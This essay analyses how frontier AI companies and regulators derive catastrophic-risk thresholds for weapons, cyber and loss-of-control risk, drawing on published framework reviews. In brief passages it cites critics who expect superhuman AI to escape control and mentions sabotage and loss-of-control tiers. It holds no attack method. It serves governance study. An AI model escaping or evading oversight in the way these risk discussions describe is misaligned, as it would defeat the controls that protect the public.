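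The new document has three tiers for each risk it grades. In biology, Tier 2 repeats the older High tier almost word for word, including the comparison with the tools of 2021, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The cyber tiers also follow the older wording closely. But the new document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

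If OpenAI had derived its tiers from the amount of harm, we would expect the tiers to change when that amount changes. Suppose that attacks killing thousands of people happen 0.0005 times a year, and attacks killing more than 50 happen ten times as often. If society will tolerate an additional 0.001 attacks a year in either case, the formula U = 1 + A/B permits an uplift of 3× for the first group and only 1.2× for the second. The tier could stay at 3× if society would tolerate ten times as many additional attacks in the wider group. That would be reasonable, since aviation regulators also allow less severe failures to happen more often, but someone would have had to decide it, and OpenAI doesn't mention making that decision.

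There is an innocent explanation. OpenAI published the older tiers in April 2025, and California enacted its figure of 50 people that September. OpenAI appears to have taken the lower figure from the statute to define which risks the document must cover, then reused the tiers its staff already worked with. It acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. (The new document mentions only fatalities beside the figure of 50, while the law also counts serious injuries, but this is probably shorthand because OpenAI elsewhere includes every catastrophic risk under California's law.)

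This explanation is convincing, and the mismatch isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the original tiers carelessly. The lower figure even fits chemistry better, because a novice with a known chemical weapon is more likely to kill 50 people than thousands. But the explanation means that the tiers didn't come from the only death toll in the document. To trace them, a reader has to go back to the Preparedness Framework and the unpublished threat models behind it.

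OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says it also documents why it accepts each model's risks, including the conditions under which that justification might fail. It publishes neither the estimates nor a justification. The justification concerns whether a particular model is safe enough to use, not why a tier begins where it does.

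The estimates may also be less informative than they sound. In another passage, OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". If the estimate is just the placement of a model in Tier 2, it provides no independent support for where Tier 2 was set. The Code would probably allow this, since it accepts a qualitative score.

The summary omits other parts of the EU framework. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and publishes no tiers. The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and the summary contains no such estimate. The fuller framework may include both the tiers and the estimate.

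OpenAI explains why it concentrates on biological and chemical weapons and leaves out nuclear ones. It says nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Critics can test that reasoning against what is known about nuclear programmes, but OpenAI gives no comparably testable reason for starting Tier 2 at "meaningful" help.

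### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind updated its existing framework in April 2026 and doesn't appear to have written a separate one for regulators. The company considers a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached none of its thresholds, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This rule is clear, but it depends entirely on the thresholds being set correctly. If a threshold is too high, the company will classify a dangerous model as acceptable without assessing its risk further.

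Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how frequent and severe similar harms have been. These factors would all belong in a risk model. The company also considers what other public models can do, because it thinks a release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes that comparison for information a model provides, so a risk could count as catastrophic under state law even if Google DeepMind treats the marginal risk as low. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and aims to balance safety with innovation.

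The April update also added a lower tier for weapons, which covers "significant" harm, while the existing tier covers "severe" harm. A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice. The reviewer welcomed the earlier tier but thought the company could better justify the levels it had chosen. The extra tier gives people more warning, but it also creates another threshold to justify.

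Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law took effect. According to its announcement, Anthropic has a tiered system that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. The cyber tiers have no equivalent in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it set the compliance tiers.

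An outsider now has to compare two frameworks from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The same reviewer doubts that either company needed two. A company might reasonably want to experiment in its voluntary policy without changing a legal document each time, but a single explanation of how the two sets of tiers relate would make both easier to check.

### What a justification looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers sample text based mainly on the EU Code. METR warns that the sample may not fully meet the Code and doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. Even so, it is a good guide to what a company might write.

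In the sample, a model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The justification is that such a model would remove barriers to sophisticated attacks and could make destructive operations larger and more frequent, overwhelming existing defences. This is a sound reason to worry about automated hacking, but it would support a limit of four or 16 hours equally well.

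The 50% success rate has the same problem. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 16% of the time has about a 50% chance of solving a challenge within four attempts. The sample paragraph doesn't include an assumption about how many attempts an attacker can make.

For biological and chemical weapons, METR's sample tier concerns attacks that kill more than 100 people. A model reaches the tier if it performs about as well on relevant tests as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent or Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, suggests otherwise. METR chose those models because their developers had adopted precautions in case they were dangerous. This approach is cautious and easy to apply, but a company that adopted the text would be basing its threshold on other companies' uncertainty. The threshold would trace back to Anthropic's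 decision that it couldn't rule out a danger.

Elsewhere the sample has blanks for developers to fill in. Its cyber scenarios cause "$X billion" in damage, and a bracketed note marks where the developer should justify when it will run its tests. METR also cautions that there is no clear mapping from test scores to real-world harm. It refers developers to existing proposals for a limit on overall risk, including Campos and colleagues' limit on damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that filled in the blanks and adopted such a limit would have some of what a derivation needs, but it would still need to calculate how often a model at the eight-hour level would cause the damage.

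### What regulators can ask for

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Requests for information are the most useful for tracing a threshold. Under the Code, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide them to the AI Office on request, so officials can ask for the reasoning behind a tier even if the company left it out of the framework. Officials could also publish guidance on how much a justification must contain, and signatories must read the Code's safety chapter together with any such guidance.

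New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The department might be able to define the phrase "in detail", for example by requiring a developer to publish its baseline and the source of each cut-off.

Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to reconsider the figure of 50 people or say how likely an incident of that size must be before the risk is too high.

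## Is the lack of a derivation a fault or a reasonable choice?

Researchers who have compared the companies' safety frameworks with risk management in older industries agree that the published thresholds lack adequate justification. But a missing derivation isn't automatically a failing, because a company may have good reasons not to calculate a number it couldn't trust, or not to publish one that would help an attacker.

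### What the reviewers found

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO 14971, without grading them. They found that the companies tended not to justify their choice of thresholds, and connected them only implicitly to the likelihood and consequences of harm. One of the most explicit explanations they found was Anthropic's statement that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on those for biological laboratories. They also couldn't tell whether a company's tiers were consistent with one another. For example, Anthropic's level-4 thresholds for weapons and for AI research may not have represented the same amount of risk, despite sharing a number.

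*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into scores. The SaferAI team marked 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning the matter to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers divided the initial marking, and two others checked the results for consistency. The median company scored 18% overall. The table gives the scores of the five developers that the team regards as leading in capabilities.

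| Developer | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta got the highest mark for setting one because it names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI and xAI earned some credit for putting figures on the harm (thousands of deaths for OpenAI and more than 100 for xAI). None of the 12 companies combined a severity with a probability. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

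Google DeepMind scored only 10% for describing its risk tolerance because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. But it scored 50%, the highest of any company, for connecting its thresholds to its safeguards. For instance, it explained that thieves who obtained a very capable model could use it to build more powerful ones.

### What a low mark can prove

Stelling and colleagues scored policy documents and ignored system cards, research papers and internal practice, so a company with careful unpublished calculations could score below one with a well-written policy that it doesn't follow. They also checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was sensible, so a company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that was far too high. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy and doesn't reflect the Risk Reports it began publishing in 2026.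 In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may weigh uncertainty internally without saying so.

The reviews aren't fully independent, either. Siméon Campos of SaferAI is an author of both, and the scoring criteria come from the framework that Campos and colleagues had proposed. The scores therefore measure how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal, and someone who rejects that ideal needn't worry about a low one. But anyone can check the main finding by reading the companies' frameworks, and the industry doesn't claim to have precise estimates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that estimates of AI risk are more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering.

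Some of the scores count in the companies' favour. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies have failed to adopt governance methods that already exist, while good methods for defining and measuring tolerable AI risk may not exist yet.

Ziosi and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their 2026 review of open problems. They say researchers lack consensus on how to build comprehensive risk models from limited historical data. They also think it is hard to tie risk acceptance criteria to harm because AI challenges established risk management. But they class the companies' inconsistent use of such criteria as a shortcoming in implementation that existing knowledge should be enough to fix. It would be unfair to blame a company for lacking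 a reliable estimate when nobody knows how to make one, but it is fairer to blame it for not writing down the estimate or guess it used.

### What outsiders can't check

Without a derivation, an outsider who suspects that a threshold is too high has no estimate to correct. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse the companies of assuming that any risk their frameworks don't address is low enough to ignore. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. One of their examples is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them because the company didn't yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack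 of understanding was not a valid reason to leave persuasion out, though an estimate putting the risk below some percentage would have been.

They are right that ignorance of a danger is no evidence that it is small. Anthropic could answer that it left persuasion out because it had no useful commitment to make, and that it never meant to suggest the risk was low. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic left it out for that reason or because it thought the risk was low.

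A common measure of harm would also make different risks easier to compare. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same limit. Without a common measure, it may spend heavily on a small risk and unknowingly neglect a larger one.

Companies could become easier to compare, though, even without deriving their thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that lead up to a dangerous ability. If every company used the list, an auditor could see which company was strictest, but not whether it was strict enough.

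A threshold that a company has moved for its own convenience is the hardest thing to detect. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final policy without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, and that the September version dropped both the multiple and the dates.

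Either company may have decided that its old figures were poor. If the figures had come from published estimates, readers could have looked for the estimate that changed. A dated log of changes, with reasons, would give readers some of the same information and take much less work to produce.

### Who chooses the risk

A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger other people must live with. Khlaaf and West argue that risk thresholds express how much exposure to risk a society or individual is willing to bear. In their view, AI companies and safety-focused organisations have taken over decisions with "life-or-death consequences" and subverted democratic processes. They call this "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They focus mainly on military uses of AI and want AI models to meet the risk thresholds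 already established for other defence and safety-critical systems.

That remedy works best where a suitable threshold already exists. For example, a model that helps control a weapon could be held to the limit for the whole weapon system. But the AI laws in the EU, California and New York set no limit on the probability that a chatbot helps a novice start an epidemic, and aviation's limit doesn't cover sabotage. Khlaaf and West's argument also applies to people outside the companies. If SaferAI or METR derived a threshold, we could check it more easily than a company's bare statement, but neither organisation has a mandate to decide what the public should accept.

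Koessler and colleagues would prefer to leave such limits to regulators, which has a precedent in the nuclear industry. British regulators consider the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable if a member of the public's chance of being killed by it exceeds one in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million per year. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it developed its safety goals.

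The industry accepts much of this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits requires "inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance structures. Its members can fairly say that they need thresholds now, before any government has provided them. That justifies a provisional limit but not an unstated one, because legislators can't easily overrule a choice they don't know about.

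### The danger of invented precision

The best reason not to derive a threshold is that the result might mislead people more than an admission of ignorance would. The Frontier Model Forum points out that numerical estimates of AI risk often come from experts rather than historical data, and experts can be badly wrong, as the virologists were about the trial of laboratory skills. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. People could also trust a figure with three decimal places more than a reference to "meaningful" help, even when both rest on the same guess.

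This is a strong argument against publishing a single figure, but a weaker one against publishing a range with its sources. Righetti's baseline, for example, was a 0.02% to 1.4% chance of an epidemic each year, with a central estimate of 0.15%. Suppose a regulator would accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in that chance. Under the formula U = 1 + A/B, AI could multiply the number of epidemics by 6 at the bottom of the range, by about 1.7 at the central estimate, and by 1.07 at the top.

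That is clearly imprecise, but a company that wanted a limit of 5× would have to explain why it preferred the lowest estimates, and anyone with better evidence about the baseline would know which figure to change.

Collman and colleagues think a company should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and then update it. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. They argue that one reason for companies to publish their numbers is to let critics dispute them. Where understanding is poor, an honest assessment will show a lot of uncertainty.

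They also want the estimates to cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which makes the charge of invented precision harder to answer. An expert can at least explain a guess about how often terrorists would succeed, but no one can give a source for the probability of a route to disaster that no one has imagined. A company could still add an allowance for such routes if it labelled the number a convention, as the European aviation regulators did when they called their figure of 100 failure conditions arbitrary.

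Older industries have ways of acting on imprecise estimates. In the nuclear industry, when a risk is neither clearly unacceptable nor clearly negligible, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Britain's upper limit is 100 times its lower one, so an estimate near the middle could be several times too high or too low without changing what the operator has to do. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the rule is vague, makes people too averse to risk and stifles innovation. The rule also requires someone to set the upper limit. Even so, regulators have enforced numerical limits without exact estimates.

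### What has to stay secret

An attacker could learn from a full threat model for a biological attack which steps are hardest and where defenders are looking. This is a good reason to withhold parts of a derivation, and Anthropic has redacted one of its eight routes to sustained help for that reason. But the risk doesn't justify withholding everything. A company could publish the yearly risk of death it accepts, its baseline and the confidence it requires before it rules out a danger, without helping anyone make a pathogen.

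If a company won't publish an estimate, Collman and colleagues suggest sharing it in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can spot weaknesses and have the power to halt dangerous research. The EU's AI Office already receives far more information from companies than the public does.

Confidential review helps only if the reviewers are independent and have enough access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Reviewers who can test a model only from the outside tend to underestimate its risks, but giving them access to its inner workings creates a risk of theft or leaks. Ziosi and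 colleagues find no consensus on how to balance these risks.

These are reasons to design the review carefully, but not to skip the derivation. Even a trustworthy reviewer can't check a derivation that the company never wrote down.

### Rough thresholds as early alarms

A threshold can be useful without being exact. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, a developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". If so, the developer assesses the danger more thoroughly and decides whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to release or train further. The capability threshold signals when this closer assessment is needed. The Forum argues that the threshold keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or adopting them too late.

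Waiting for a better threshold could also lead to more deaths. Suppose dangerous models would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards. A rough threshold is available today and would prevent 70% of them, while an exact one would prevent them all but take a year to derive. A company that waits for the exact threshold allows 1,000 deaths in total. A company that keeps using the rough one allows 300 a year, so its total stays below 1,000 for three years and passes it in the fourth. A company that starts with the rough threshold and replaces it after a year does best, with 300 deaths in total.

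The argument for speed therefore supports starting with a rough threshold, but it weakens the longer a company keeps that threshold. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, more than three years ago.

Collman and colleagues give another reason, perhaps unintentionally, to prefer a broad alarm. They doubt that every harm has a minimum set of abilities needed to cause it, which is what Google DeepMind's critical levels are meant to describe. A model might enable someone to make an engineered pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or is very good at long-term planning and delegation. A threshold derived from practical knowledge alone could miss a model that excels at planning. Anthropic's rule of protecting any model at least as capable as Opus 4 is cruder but less likely to miss such a model.

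But a rough capability threshold is safe only if it is reached too early rather than too late, and nobody can tell which will happen without some estimate of harm. The developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable at release. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An underived capability threshold would be much easier to defend if the developer derived the acceptable level of risk instead.

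### Arguing case by case

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels, which it found too rigid. In February 2026 it also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that the old system discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic now relies more on case-by-case arguments. It makes them in its Risk Reports, and it recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety, though it doesn't commit to doing so itself regardless of what others do. An argument about a particular model can draw on evidence about its safeguards and users that nobody had when they wrote the threshold. The GovAI reviewers disliked the new policy at first but came to a more positive view. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints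 than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice.

The change does not remove the incentive to ignore evidence of risk. A company that is reluctant to declare that it has reached a threshold will be just as reluctant to conclude that a catastrophe has become significantly more likely. Anthropic also writes its own reports, which the GovAI reviewers compare to "grading its own homework". It still needs a limit, because someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" more likely.

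Uncertainty is also a problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers developed them for mature technologies. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and that they could create a false sense of safety around AI. If the risks are too poorly understood to derive a threshold, a company will also struggle to show that a particular model is safe.

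### Disagreements about facts and about who decides

Several of these disputes are about facts, such as whether expert estimates are good enough to place a threshold even roughly, how much a published threat model would help an attacker, whether today's thresholds come early enough, and how large the risk is. Collman and colleagues predict that an honest estimate of the total risk would show continued development to be reckless, largely because they expect superhuman AI to escape control. The companies presumably disagree, since they are continuing development. If both sides published their estimates, readers could at least see where their assumptions differ.

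No measurement can settle how many expected deaths a society should accept in return for faster medical research, or who has the right to accept them on its behalf. The sides disagree less on the second question than their language suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, Koessler and colleagues, and Khlaaf and West all think that companies shouldn't have the final word, but they differ over what should happen in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, while Khlaaf and West want AI models to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems.

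Whether a missing derivation is a fault also depends on what people use a safety framework for. Stelling and colleagues observe that vague wording and frequent revision may suit a framework that helps a company learn to manage new risks, but are more worrying in one that regulators and the public use to hold the company to account. It was reasonable to treat the first framework, which Anthropic wrote in 2023, as an experiment. But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company that wants the public to rely on its thresholds should tell the public how much risk they allow.
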